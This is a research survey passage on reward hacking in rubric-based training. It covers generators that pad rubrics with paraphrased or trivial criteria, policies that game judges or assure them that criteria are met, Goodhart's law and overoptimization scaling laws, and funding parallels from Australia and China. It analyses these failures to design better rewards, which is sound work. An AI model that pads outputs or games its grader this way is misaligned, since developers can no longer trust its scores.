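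Suppose a rubric generator earns one point for each criterion that a checker accepts as valid. For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, it has already written that the answer should warn of serious bleeding. It could next write a criterion that names the signs of bleeding that need urgent care, but this takes medical knowledge and the criterion may contain a mistake. It could also write "mentions that the combination can cause heavy bleeding", "uses clear language" or "responds to the question about ibuprofen". If the checker accepts the medical criterion 60% of the time and each of the others 95% of the time, the three easy criteria earn 2.85 points on average and the medical one earns 0.6. With no limit on length, the generator would score highest on average by writing all four, but the easy criteria earn points more reliably and take less skill to write.

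The checker may be right to accept all of them, since each is reasonable to ask of an answer. The rubric still gets worse, because the warning now counts twice and the two generic criteria dilute the score.

EvoRubric and GenRubric, the two trained generators described in most detail below, do not use a raw count, so their results show how well the alternatives work but not how much padding a raw count would cause.

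### How EvoRubric rewards a set of criteria

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, train a single model both to answer questions and to write criteria for judging its own answers. Each prompt comes with a fixed base rubric of two to eight criteria, which the model wrote before training. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to the prompt.
2. It reads these answers and the existing criteria, and proposes four separate sets of new criteria. Its instructions allow up to ten per set.
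3. A frozen copy of the original model checks each proposal. It rejects criteria that are false, trivial or impossible to measure, that repeat the base rubric, or that reward length or formatting for their own sake.
4. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges all eight answers on the criteria that pass.
5. Each set of criteria and each answer gets a reward, and both kinds of reward update the same model.

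One of the four sets also adds new criteria to a pool of at most ten, which is included in the model's input again the next time the prompt comes up.

The reward for a set uses shares instead of a count. Let $v$ be the share of proposed criteria that the check accepts, and $d$ the share of accepted criteria on which the eight answers get different verdicts. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores that this set gives the eight answers and the average scores from the other sets. Then, for a set of $K$ criteria,

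$$R=\underbrace{v}_{\text{valid}}+\underbrace{v\,d}_{\text{separates answers}}+\underbrace{v\max(0,\rho)}_{\text{agrees with other sets}}-\underbrace{\min\left\{1,\max\left\{0,\tfrac{K-10}{10}\right\}\right\}}_{\text{count penalty}}.$$

Two further deductions apply to very long outputs and to sets that give most criteria the same number of points. Without deductions, a perfect set earns 3.

Dividing by the number of criteria removes the direct payment for length, but it doesn't stop padding. If every criterion in a set is valid and separates the answers, a paraphrase leaves both shares at 1, so repetition costs nothing. If some criteria are invalid, a paraphrase of a good one raises the reward, because the mistakes become a smaller share of the list. (Trivial true claims raise the precision of a partly wrong answer in the same way.)

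Suppose a set has five criteria, four of them valid and three of them separating the answers, and $\rho$ is 0.6. The generator then pads the set with paraphrases of its good criteria. The validity check looks for overlap with the base rubric, so assume it accepts paraphrases of new criteria. Assume also that $\rho$ stays the same.

| Criteria in the set | Reward before the penalty | Count penalty | Reward |
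|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.88 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 0 | **2.24** |
| 15 | 2.36 | 0.5 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 2.42 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 30 | 2.48 | 1 | 1.48 |

With the penalty, the reward is highest at ten criteria, so padding a set from five to ten still raises it. The penalty stops growing at 20 criteria, and padding beyond that raises the reward slightly. A deduction that all four sets share also has no effect under GRPO, so if every set had more than 20 criteria, the penalty would not push the generator back toward ten. The deduction for long outputs starts at 4,096 tokens, which leaves room for about 100 criteria of 40 tokens each. The instruction to write at most ten criteria probably keeps most sets from exceeding 20.

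Rewarding a share also encourages lists that are too short, as with the fraction of correct diagnoses. A list with a single criterion that is sure to be valid and separates the answers gets full marks for validity and separation. The agreement term probably discourages such lists, because one criterion sorts the answers into only two groups and can't closely match the finer scores of the other sets.

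The instructions and the reward conflict when the existing criteria already cover everything. The generator is then supposed to return an empty list, which gets a reward of 0, but a single valid criterion gets at least 1 even if every answer meets it. Training therefore favours adding a criterion even when none is missing.

### What auditors found in the pools

Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics examined the pools for 20 medical prompts after each of four passes through the training data. They also examined the pools from a training run without the validity check. A majority vote decided whether each criterion was valid. For the 8B model, the final pools contained these faults:

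| Fault | With the check (157 criteria) | Without it (192 criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with medical facts | 2.55% | 15.63% |
| Repeats an existing criterion | 1.27% | 7.81% |
| Demands an irrelevant style | 1.27% | 5.21% |
| Rewards length for its own sake | 0 | 5.21% |
| Can't be measured | 0 | 2.60% |
| Trivial | 0 | 2.60% |
| **All invalid criteria** | 5.10% | 39.06% |

Of the 75 invalid criteria found without the check, 30 were medical errors and only 20 were padding in the narrow sense, meaning duplicates or trivial entries. Without the check, the generator was rewarded for separating answers and agreeing with the other sets, and a false criterion can do both. For instance, a criterion that rewards agreeing with a patient's mistaken belief may separate answers very well.

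Without the check, the invalid share also grew during training, from 12.08% after the first pass to 39.06% after the fourth. With the check, it still rose, but only from 1.08% to 5.10%. The check agreed with the human auditors only 78.5% of the time, so 5.10% is perhaps lower than one would expect.

Repetition is more common than the table suggests. The auditors also counted the distinct, valid dimensions that the pools added to the base rubrics. These fell from 89.19% of all entries after the first pass (about 165 of 185) to 75.16% after the fourth (about 118 of 157). Only 8 of the final 157 entries were invalid, so another 31 were valid but added no distinct dimension. Such entries made up about 20% of the pools, up from about 10% after the first pass. The 14B model ended with almost the same proportion.

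Most of these 31 entries are probably paraphrases of other new criteria. The validity check compares proposals with the base rubric, and the pool itself rejects only exact copies of text it already contains. When the pool is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, so a paraphrase can push out a criterion about something different. But paraphrasing may not explain the whole decline. The pool also drops criteria that every answer now satisfies, so the generator may have fewer new distinctions to find as the answers improve.

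Guan and colleagues measured how each part of the method affected the answers by removing one part at a time and training Qwen3-8B on medical prompts three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no role in training, graded the results on HealthBench and on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese clinical test.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.19 | 49.25 |
| Base rubric only | 38.89 | 52.95 |
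| Full method | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| Without training the generator | 41.58 | 49.93 |
| Without the reward for separating answers | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| Without the reward for agreement | 40.80 | 50.16 |
| Without the pool | 42.26 | 52.41 |
| Without the validity check | 43.13 | 47.81 |

Removing the validity check lowered the HealthBench score by only 2 points, even though more than a third of the audited criteria were then invalid. On LLMEval-Med, the same change left the model scoring lower than it did before training. HealthBench's additive score may have hidden some of the damage. Removing the reward for separating answers had the largest effect on HealthBench and left the score at the level of the base rubric alone.

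None of these versions removes the count penalty, so its effect on the rubrics or the answers is unknown.

The same annotators compared EvoRubric's final answers to 50 medical prompts with those of a policy trained on criteria from an untrained 8B generator. EvoRubric's answers won 54% of the comparisons on conciseness and lost 10%, and won 58% on relevance and lost 12%. They lost slightly more often than they won on completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the reverse, but they compared a trained policy with an untrained model, while both policies here had trained on rubrics. EvoRubric won 21 comparisons on overall quality and lost 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

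### Comparing verdicts to find redundant criteria

EvoRubric checks the wording of a criterion, while other methods check which answers satisfy it. These methods easily detect a criterion that every answer meets, but paraphrased criteria are harder to detect.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, train a generator without training a policy alongside it. The generator writes eight rubrics for a question, a fixed model writes one answer guided by each rubric, and every rubric then scores every answer. A rubric's main reward is the average score of its answer across all the rubrics:

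$$r_i=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score that rubric $j$ gives the answer written from rubric $i$, $P_j$ is the total of rubric $j$'s positive points, and $m$ is the number of well-formed rubrics, at most eight. A rubric that covers only one aspect of the question tends to produce an answer that does badly on the others.

Each criterion also earns a small reward of its own for separating the answers, and loses some for redundancy. The redundancy of criterion $k$ in a rubric with $K$ criteria is

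$$u_k=\frac{\text{number of other criteria with the same verdict on every answer}}{K}.$$

Suppose three of ten criteria are paraphrases and always get the same verdicts. Each then has a redundancy of 0.2, which the method multiplies by 0.1, so each loses 0.02. If half the answers meet the criterion, each copy also gains about 0.05 for separating the answers that meet it from those that don't. A third wording therefore still scores higher than a new criterion that every answer meets, which gains nothing for separation. The penalty exceeds the gain only when copies of this criterion fill more than half of the rubric.

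The test requires all the verdicts to match, which makes it sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, independently for each wording, two perfect paraphrases match on all eight answers only 45% of the time. In practice, a judge probably makes similar mistakes on similar wordings, so the test should catch more paraphrases than that. The test can also flag two unrelated criteria. If 95% of answers meet each one, their verdicts match on all eight answers 45% of the time.

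To evaluate the generator, Chen and colleagues scored eight models' answers to each of 700 questions with expert rubrics and again with generated rubrics. The table shows how closely the two resulting rankings agreed for the 8B generator. Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Reward used in training | Spearman's correlation | Best answer agrees with the expert rubric |
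|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.324 | 27.4% |
| Average score across rubrics | 0.438 | 37.3% |
| Also separation by the whole rubric | 0.444 | 34.8% |
| Also separation by each criterion | 0.443 | 34.4% |
| Also redundancy, weight 0.1 | 0.452 | 37.6% |
| The same, with redundancy weight 0.3 | 0.428 | 31.7% |
| The same, with redundancy weight 0.5 | 0.418 | 33.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the average score across rubrics. The redundancy penalty added 0.009 to the correlation. Larger penalties lowered it, possibly because good answers often meet several distinct requirements together, so a strong penalty also removes useful criteria. The differences are small, and Chen and colleagues give no error bars for them.

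### Correct answers, limited pools and item response theory

When questions have known answers, a model that writes criteria can learn from whether its criteria are associated with correct solutions. Sheng and colleagues (2026) use this approach in RLCER. According to Guan and colleagues, RLCER trains one model both to solve problems and to write rubrics, and selects criteria by their association with correct final answers.

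Suppose a test selects criteria by their correlation with correctness, and four of eight solutions to a problem are correct. A criterion that all four correct solutions and one incorrect solution meet has a correlation of 0.77. A criterion that all eight meet has no correlation because it doesn't vary, so the test can discard it. A paraphrase of the first criterion also has a correlation of 0.77, so the test keeps both unless a separate rule compares the criteria with each other. The test also needs a reliable set of correct answers, which medical advice and essays usually lack.

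DR Tulu, a 2025 system from Shao and colleagues for training research assistants, generates criteria with GPT-4.1, which it doesn't train. GPT-4.1 reads the policy's current answers and the existing rubric before proposing criteria, and the system keeps a pool of criteria and filters out uninformative ones. Because GPT-4.1 receives no reward, training can't teach it to pad the rubric. It may still write too many criteria, but the pool's limited size restricts how many count.

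Guan and colleagues tried this approach in their medical setting. The policy scored 42.25 on HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the generator, 39.53 with an untrained 8B generator, and 45.13 with EvoRubric. The GPT-4.1 calls cost about $186 per training run. The experiment didn't test all of DR Tulu, which also trains a model to search and cite sources.

Yazdani and colleagues leave the rubric as it is and change how much each verdict counts. In their item response model, answer $i$ has a quality $z_i$, and criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The probability that the answer meets the criterion is

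$$P_{ij}=\Phi\bigl(a_j(z_i-b_j)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z_i$ that best explains all the verdicts on the answer, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average:

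$$\hat z_i=\arg\max_z\left[\sum_j\log \Pr(\text{verdict}_{ij}\mid z)-\frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

Meeting an easy criterion raises this estimate only slightly. If an answer has a 90% chance of meeting the criterion, a pass shifts the estimate one ninth as much as a failure does. Generic criteria therefore count for less, without anyone having to identify them.

Paraphrased criteria still distort the estimate, because the model treats verdicts as independent given the answer's quality. With $\sigma=1$, an answer that meets a single criterion with $a_j=1$ and $b_j=0$ gets an estimated quality of 0.51. If the rubric contains that criterion in three wordings and the answer meets all of them, the estimate rises to 0.94. The distortion is smaller than with a plain sum, which would triple the points, but the method still counts the same fact as new evidence. When Yazdani and colleagues tested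 the independence assumption, it failed most clearly for pairs of criteria with similar text.

The method beat ordinary rubric rewards by 1.7 points when training Qwen3.5-4B. With two other base models the difference was close to zero (−0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B). Each figure comes from one training run per condition.

### When more criteria help

*GenRubric* also provides some of the best evidence for long rubrics. Its 8B generator writes rubrics of about 1,250 tokens, compared with 647 for GPT-5.2, which wrote the next longest. They still agree slightly better with the expert rubrics (0.452 against 0.434). The main reward encourages this length because a rubric with more requirements should lead to an answer that satisfies more of the other rubrics. Chen and colleagues limit each rubric to 2,048 tokens but add no penalty for the number of criteria. The length may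 also come from the earlier imitation stage, which used examples from RubricHub, whose rubrics are long.

Agreement with experts is a limited test of these rubrics. Both rubrics add up points, so both may favour longer answers. The eight models also differ greatly in ability, which makes their answers easier to rank. On the three answers that the expert rubric ranked highest for each question, the 8B generator's correlation fell to 0.209. That was still the best result of any model tested, so the long rubrics captured some finer differences. But Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy on the long rubrics, and a rubric that ranks finished answers well can still be easy to exploit in training.

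*Auto-Rubric as Reward* is often relevant evidence for the same reason, since it found that accuracy kept rising as the generator wrote more. The task is to predict which of two generated images people prefer. For each pair of example images with a known preference, a model writes several candidate rubrics that explain the choice. It checks whether each candidate leads back to the preferred image, revises or discards those that don't, and merges the rest into one rubric. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the results were:

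| Candidate rubrics per example pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (judge without a rubric) | 67.2% |
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

These numbers count candidate rubrics before merging, not criteria in the final rubric, so the theory section's comparison with one and twenty independent criteria doesn't hold. The paper doesn't report how the length of the merged rubric changed, so the gain may come from a longer rubric or from choosing among more candidates. The second explanation would favor proposing many criteria and keeping few.

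The judge also reads the whole rubric and makes a single choice between the images. Criteria aren't scored separately, so an image can't collect points by satisfying the easy ones. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* suggests that noisy criteria do little harm in training because the reward averages over them, but a single choice doesn't average over criteria. The accuracy test used finished images and a fixed judge, so it can't show whether rubrics built from twenty candidates would be harder or easier to exploit.

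Better guidance helped far more than additional candidates. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.0% when the generator also received examples of human preferences with explanations. Those examples came from each benchmark's own training data, so the generator probably learned something about the preferences specific to that benchmark as well as about image quality.

When Yazdani and colleagues trained a policy with only a random half of the criteria judged, the average score fell by 2.3 points with the ordinary reward and by 1.6 with the item response reward. All the answers in a group got the same verdict on between 52% and 81% of the criteria. But the criteria that separate the answers differ between prompts and change as the policy learns, so a random cut removes useful ones too.

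They then chose the criteria by Fisher information, a measure of how much a verdict is expected to reveal about an answer's quality. For one criterion it is

$$I_j(z)=a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{P(1-P)},\qquad u=a_j(z-b_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density and $P$ is the chance of meeting the criterion. The information is highest when that chance is 50%. The method judges the most informative criterion, updates its estimates of the answers' quality, and then chooses the next one.

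With half the criteria chosen this way, the policy scored within 0.1 points of ordinary training on the full rubric, and each training step took about a quarter less time, which helps save money. The choice of criteria mattered less than this suggests, because the score was only about 0.4 points above the item response method with a random half. It was more than a point below that method with all the criteria. These scores all measure how many criteria the answers meet, so they can't show whether a shorter rubric would have led to less padding.

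Adding criteria helps most when each new one distinguishes answers that the existing ones score the same. EvoRubric's results fit this. Adding criteria to the base rubric raised the HealthBench score by about 6 points when the generator was rewarded for criteria that separate answers, but by almost nothing without that reward.

### How finely to split a requirement

The number of criteria in a rubric depends on how its author divides up the requirements. Suppose a rubric has six requirements of equal weight, so each is worth about 17% of the score. If the author splits one requirement into five criteria and gives each the usual number of points, that requirement is now worth half the score. If the five criteria don't overlap, a check for duplicates won't detect the problem.

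Dividing a criterion's original points among its five parts restores its weight, but it still changes the incentive by moving the rubric towards additive aggregation. If an answer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each part, it earns 80% of the points on average. If a single criterion required all five parts, the answer would earn only 33% on average, because $0.8^5\approx0.33$.

Keeping several requirements in one criterion also leads to judging errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often credit a compound criterion when only part of it is met. Smaller criteria make that mistake less likely.

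Developers' guidelines differ on how finely to divide criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* recommends the smallest unit that still means something. Chen and colleagues print a rubric with much broader criteria, one of which requires an accurate explanation of at least three architectural features of the Taj Mahal and their functions. Their judge must mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it is missing, although examples introduced by "such as" are optional. In *EvoRubric*, the generator has to match the length and level of detail of the existing criteria, so the breadth of each new criterion depends on how the base rubric divides the subject.

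Guidelines against overlap are more consistent, but they are hard to follow. EvoRubric's generator is not allowed to repeat an existing criterion in meaning or scope, yet about a fifth of the final pool consisted of valid entries that added nothing distinct. The boundary can be unclear, as in an example about storing insulin. The base rubric already has a criterion on how long opened insulin keeps at room temperature, "depending on the formulation". A new criterion covers the durations for different types of insulin, which is more specific but overlaps with it. Another new criterion rewards telling the patient to consult the package insert, a pharmacist or a healthcare provider. That is close to "consult a doctor", which the validity check's instructions give as an example of a trivial criterion unless the case makes it important.

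Finer splitting is also easy to mistake for better quality. In a blind test on 100 medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred EvoRubric's criteria to those of an untrained generator 72% of the time. It was instructed to look for professional, granular and discriminating rubrics, so it could have favored a more finely divided rubric whether or not the division was useful.

Guan and colleagues limit how far splitting can distort the reward for answers. In the insulin example, the four new criteria are worth 24 points in total, so they would outweigh the base rubric's 17 positive points in a single sum. EvoRubric instead divides each list's score by that list's own total, so the base rubric can contribute at most 1, and the pool and the newly proposed sets at most 0.5 each. If the generator splits one requirement into five, it can therefore take weight from other new criteria, but it can't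 reduce the points available from the base rubric.

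## Comparison with other cases of Goodhart's law

A rubric generator that pads its list is one of many cases where a measure rises but what it is meant to measure doesn't. Some others have clearer theory or longer records than rubric training, but they are a good guide to count rewards only if they fail for similar reasons.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart made his original claim in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This means the link between two quantities weakens, but the outcome does not necessarily get worse. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

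The regressional variant comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the highest scores tend to reflect favorable errors as well as real quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. With a rubric, the noise is the judge's mistakes. If these account for 30% of the variance in scores, and quality and error are both normally distributed, then an answer that scores 10 points above average has an expected quality only 7 points above average. Dilution increases the share of the variance that comes from the judge's mistakes.

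With normally distributed errors, a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why ratings fell in the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, a higher score may go with lower quality among the top scores. A share of rubric points can't exceed 1, which limits the size of its errors, but a count of facts has no such limit. A policy also learns which of the judge's mistakes recur, so much of its undeserved credit isn't due to chance.

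In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. One cause is a formula that omits terms because they are small in the observed range. An additive rubric does this by giving a criterion the same points regardless of how much else the answer contains. Another reminder does little harm in an answer of 2,000 characters, but in one of 10,000 it may make an emergency referral harder to notice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fits this account, since appropriateness fell after long reinforcement learning but not after imitation of the best of six answers. A count can also fail in ordinary cases. When the ibuprofen rubric listed the signs of bleeding in four wordings, an answer with a dangerous falsehood ranked first among four ordinary answers.

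The causal variant arises when someone changes the measure without changing what it normally reflects. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' grades. Similarly, doctors who understand a case probably mention more relevant details, but training a model to mention more details doesn't give it their understanding. This may be why Mahmoud and colleagues' policy improved much more on disclaimers than on specific facts. The comparison doesn't apply to every criterion. A warning about bleeding is part of what makes the ibuprofen answer good, so a policy that learns to include it gives a better answer.

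The adversarial variant involves an agent with different goals. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A generator that earns a point per valid criterion does something similar when it pads its list with paraphrases.

However, the breeders had their own goals and knew what the officials wanted. A generator can game a reward without either, because training reinforces whatever scored well. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a version in which an incentive aligns the agent with the measure, and the agent's efforts then lead to regressional or extremal problems. That seems closer to ordinary training. Policies that assure the judge they have met the rubric look more adversarial, but reinforcement can also produce this behavior without any plan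 to deceive.

### When a count and a measure of quality disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, leave mechanisms aside and ask whether two rewards can ever disagree about which of two policies is better. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected rewards of policy $\pi$ under the two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

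$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In one of their examples, a count reward gives a robot one point for each room it cleans, whatever the room is worth to the owner. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, any larger set of rooms is worth more than any smaller set. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot earns more points for cleaning the attic and bedroom (two points, worth 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen alone (one point, worth 3). Equal points are therefore safe here only if a larger set of rooms is never worth less than a smaller one.

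That test assumes that the robot always cleans the same rooms. A language model samples its answers, so it can give a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The table uses the points from the original ibuprofen rubric and adds invented quality values.

| Policy | Expected points | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Always the thorough answer | 17 | 10 |
| Always the short answer | 12 | 8 |
| Always the mixed answer | 9 | 1 |
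| Always the reckless answer | −6 | 0 |
| Thorough half the time, mixed half the time | 13 | 5.5 |

Points and quality rank the four answers in the same order. But the last policy, which mixes answers, earns more points than the short answer, even though it tells half of its patients that a few ibuprofen tablets will do no harm. Skalse and colleagues prove that such disagreements between two rewards are nearly unavoidable. If policies can mix answers in any proportion, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

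By Skalse and colleagues' definition, practically every count reward is hackable, and so is practically every capped, penalised or grouped version, so the definition can't help a developer choose between them. A reward is hackable if some step could raise the count and lower quality, regardless of how likely training is to produce that step or how much harm it would do. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

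*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

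If appropriateness is the true reward, the additive policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* meets the new threshold, because it ended up scoring lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The emotion model that wrote long lists of synonyms might not meet it. Its accuracy rose, so whether it became worse than the untrained model depends on how much readers mind the extra words. Applying this definition requires an agreed measure of quality, and the judges of the medical answers disagreed with each other.

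### A proxy that rises while the reference falls

Measuring true quality over a whole training run would take a great many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised GPT-3-era policies against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and recorded both the gold and proxy scores.

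The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-$n$ sampling reaches its largest gain, 1.25, at $d=2.5$. At $d=5$ the gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

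"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline in the gold score. A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more, although the paper compared only two policy sizes. Penalising KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early. The paper attributes the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the usual regressional noise would only slow the gold score's rise.

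In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the rubric run with a weak judge looks much like Gao and colleagues' curve, with the panel's score in place of the gold score. The run with the strong judge differs because the panel's preference depended on whether it had the rubrics. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the policy did well on the labels, but the labels didn't match what people want. They say this mismatch between labels and what people want is the main thing their experiment leaves out. Unhelpful additions that do meet a criterion are an example of it, so the curve is better evidence about false credit than about rewards that count criteria.

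Later work has mostly confirmed this rise and fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that other researchers found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that combining several reward models can reduce the damage.

Their own study adds a rule for the effect of the amount of training data, which Gao and colleagues couldn't describe cleanly. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ itself fitted about equally well. Their theory also implies that a developer should let the policy's distance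 from its starting point grow only as fast as $\log M$.

Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a policy. Their rule doesn't transfer directly to a written rubric, because a written rubric isn't fitted to comparisons.

### Universities paid per publication

Human institutions have used rewards similar to count rewards for much longer. In 1995, the Australian government added publication counts to the formula it used to distribute part of its research funding among universities. A refereed article earned one unit and a book earned five, regardless of quality. A unit was worth 761 Australian dollars in 1996 and 3,307 in 2002.

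In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler (2003) found that Australia's share of the papers in a major citation index had risen by 25% in a decade. Over part of the same period, the country's citation impact fell from sixth to tenth among 11 wealthy countries. In *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, Butler (2004) sorted the journals in the index into quarters by how often other papers cited their articles. The table shows how Australian universities' share of the papers in each quarter changed.

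| Journals, by citation rate | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

The largest increase was in the journals where publishing is probably easiest. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. Australian hospitals and government research agencies, which the formula didn't cover, showed no similar turning point. This is fairly good evidence that the funding rules increased output, although it is still a before-and-after comparison.

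The evidence that quality fell is much weaker. Output in the top quarter grew too, and average quality can fall even as the number of good papers rises. If universities had started with 100 papers in each quarter, these growth rates would have added 43 papers to the top half but cut its share of the total from 50% to 41%.

In 2017, three researchers reanalysed the Australian case with longer time series and also tried to reconstruct Butler's data. They concluded that both output and quality had improved, and that if funding by output affects quality at all, the effect is positive. Butler replied that they had misunderstood the Australian context. In *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), the same researchers also dispute a claim that Norway's funding model, which takes publication quality into account, works better than Australia's did. They argue that the evidence offered for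 this claim contradicts it.

The dates weaken the claim that counting publications lowered quality. Australia fell from sixth to tenth place between 1988 and 1993, before publications entered the formula. LabOnline's *The performance of Australian science*, a summary of an earlier report by Butler, likewise places the loss in the late 1980s and adds that citations later grew in line with publications. The formula may have slowed a recovery, but it can't have caused the earlier decline. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* blames a broader culture of evaluation, which is harder to date and test.

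Some people welcomed the growth because output in the best journals had also increased. Butler replied in 2004 that the government had meant to distribute money according to quality, which a count of papers doesn't measure. Unlike her other objection, this one doesn't depend on the citation data.

### Patents paid for when granted

Chinese provinces began to subsidise patents in 1999, and nearly all did so by 2007. Some paid the fee for filing an application or having it examined. Others paid a reward only if the patent office granted the patent, which should discourage worthless applications.

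In *Patent statistics*, Dang and Motohashi (2015) matched patent records with surveys of Chinese firms and estimated that the subsidies raised patent counts by more than 30%. In a manuscript version, they estimated that the subsidies raised a typical firm's applications by 23% and its granted patents by 26%. They were surprised that grants rose as much as applications, since examiners should have rejected the weaker applications.

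Dang and Motohashi attribute this to firms changing what they asked for. A patent's claims define what it protects, and a narrow claim is easier to get but also easier for competitors to avoid. They measured breadth by counting the nouns in each patent's main claim, reasoning that each additional noun usually adds a restriction. In about 60,000 applications, rewards for granted patents were associated with narrower claims, and applications with narrower claims were more likely to succeed. Subsidies for filing instead lowered the chance that an application would succeed.

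Paying for each patent granted is the closest human parallel to giving a rubric generator a point for each criterion a checker accepts. Rewarding only accepted patents or criteria removes the worst ones, but it also encourages whatever is easiest to get accepted, which may be a narrow patent or a paraphrased criterion.

The noun count is a rough measure, and provinces didn't adopt subsidies at random. A later evaluation of the Chinese programmes (2021) found that they improved patent quality. Even in Dang and Motohashi's data, firms that spent more on research obtained more patents, so the patent count was still somewhat informative.

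### What carries over to training

Both human cases support the view that people produce more units when every unit earns the same, and that the increase tends to be largest where units are easiest to produce. A higher standard for what counts may help if there is no easy way to meet it. Spain, for example, paid researchers bonuses for articles in roughly the top third of journals. Butler reports that output rose there too, and that the scheme achieved its aims.

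The size of the damage in the Australian case doesn't carry over to a trained policy. Australian researchers also cared about promotion, grants and the opinion of colleagues, which could all favour a few good papers over many weak ones. James Cook University had its strongest growth in the top quarter of journals. A policy keeps some good behaviour from earlier training, and a KL penalty can help preserve it, but during a training run nothing else rewards the policy for qualities that the reward omits. The policy may therefore neglect those qualities more thoroughly than a person would, as the multitask model predicts when tasks compete for effort.

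People can also lobby to keep a reward that benefits them, which a policy in training can't do. In 1999 the Australian government proposed dropping publications from the university funding formula, but gave up the idea after the universities' association objected. More than half of the universities were earning an above-average share of their formula funding from publications.

Institutions also rarely change one rule at a time. Australia turned many colleges into universities in 1988, just before publications surged, and Chinese firms were increasing their research spending while the subsidies spread. Researchers who train models can hold everything else fixed, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did when it grouped the same criteria differently. One such comparison is better evidence on whether counting itself causes harm than another historical parallel would be, even though the training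 runs are short and rely on model judges.
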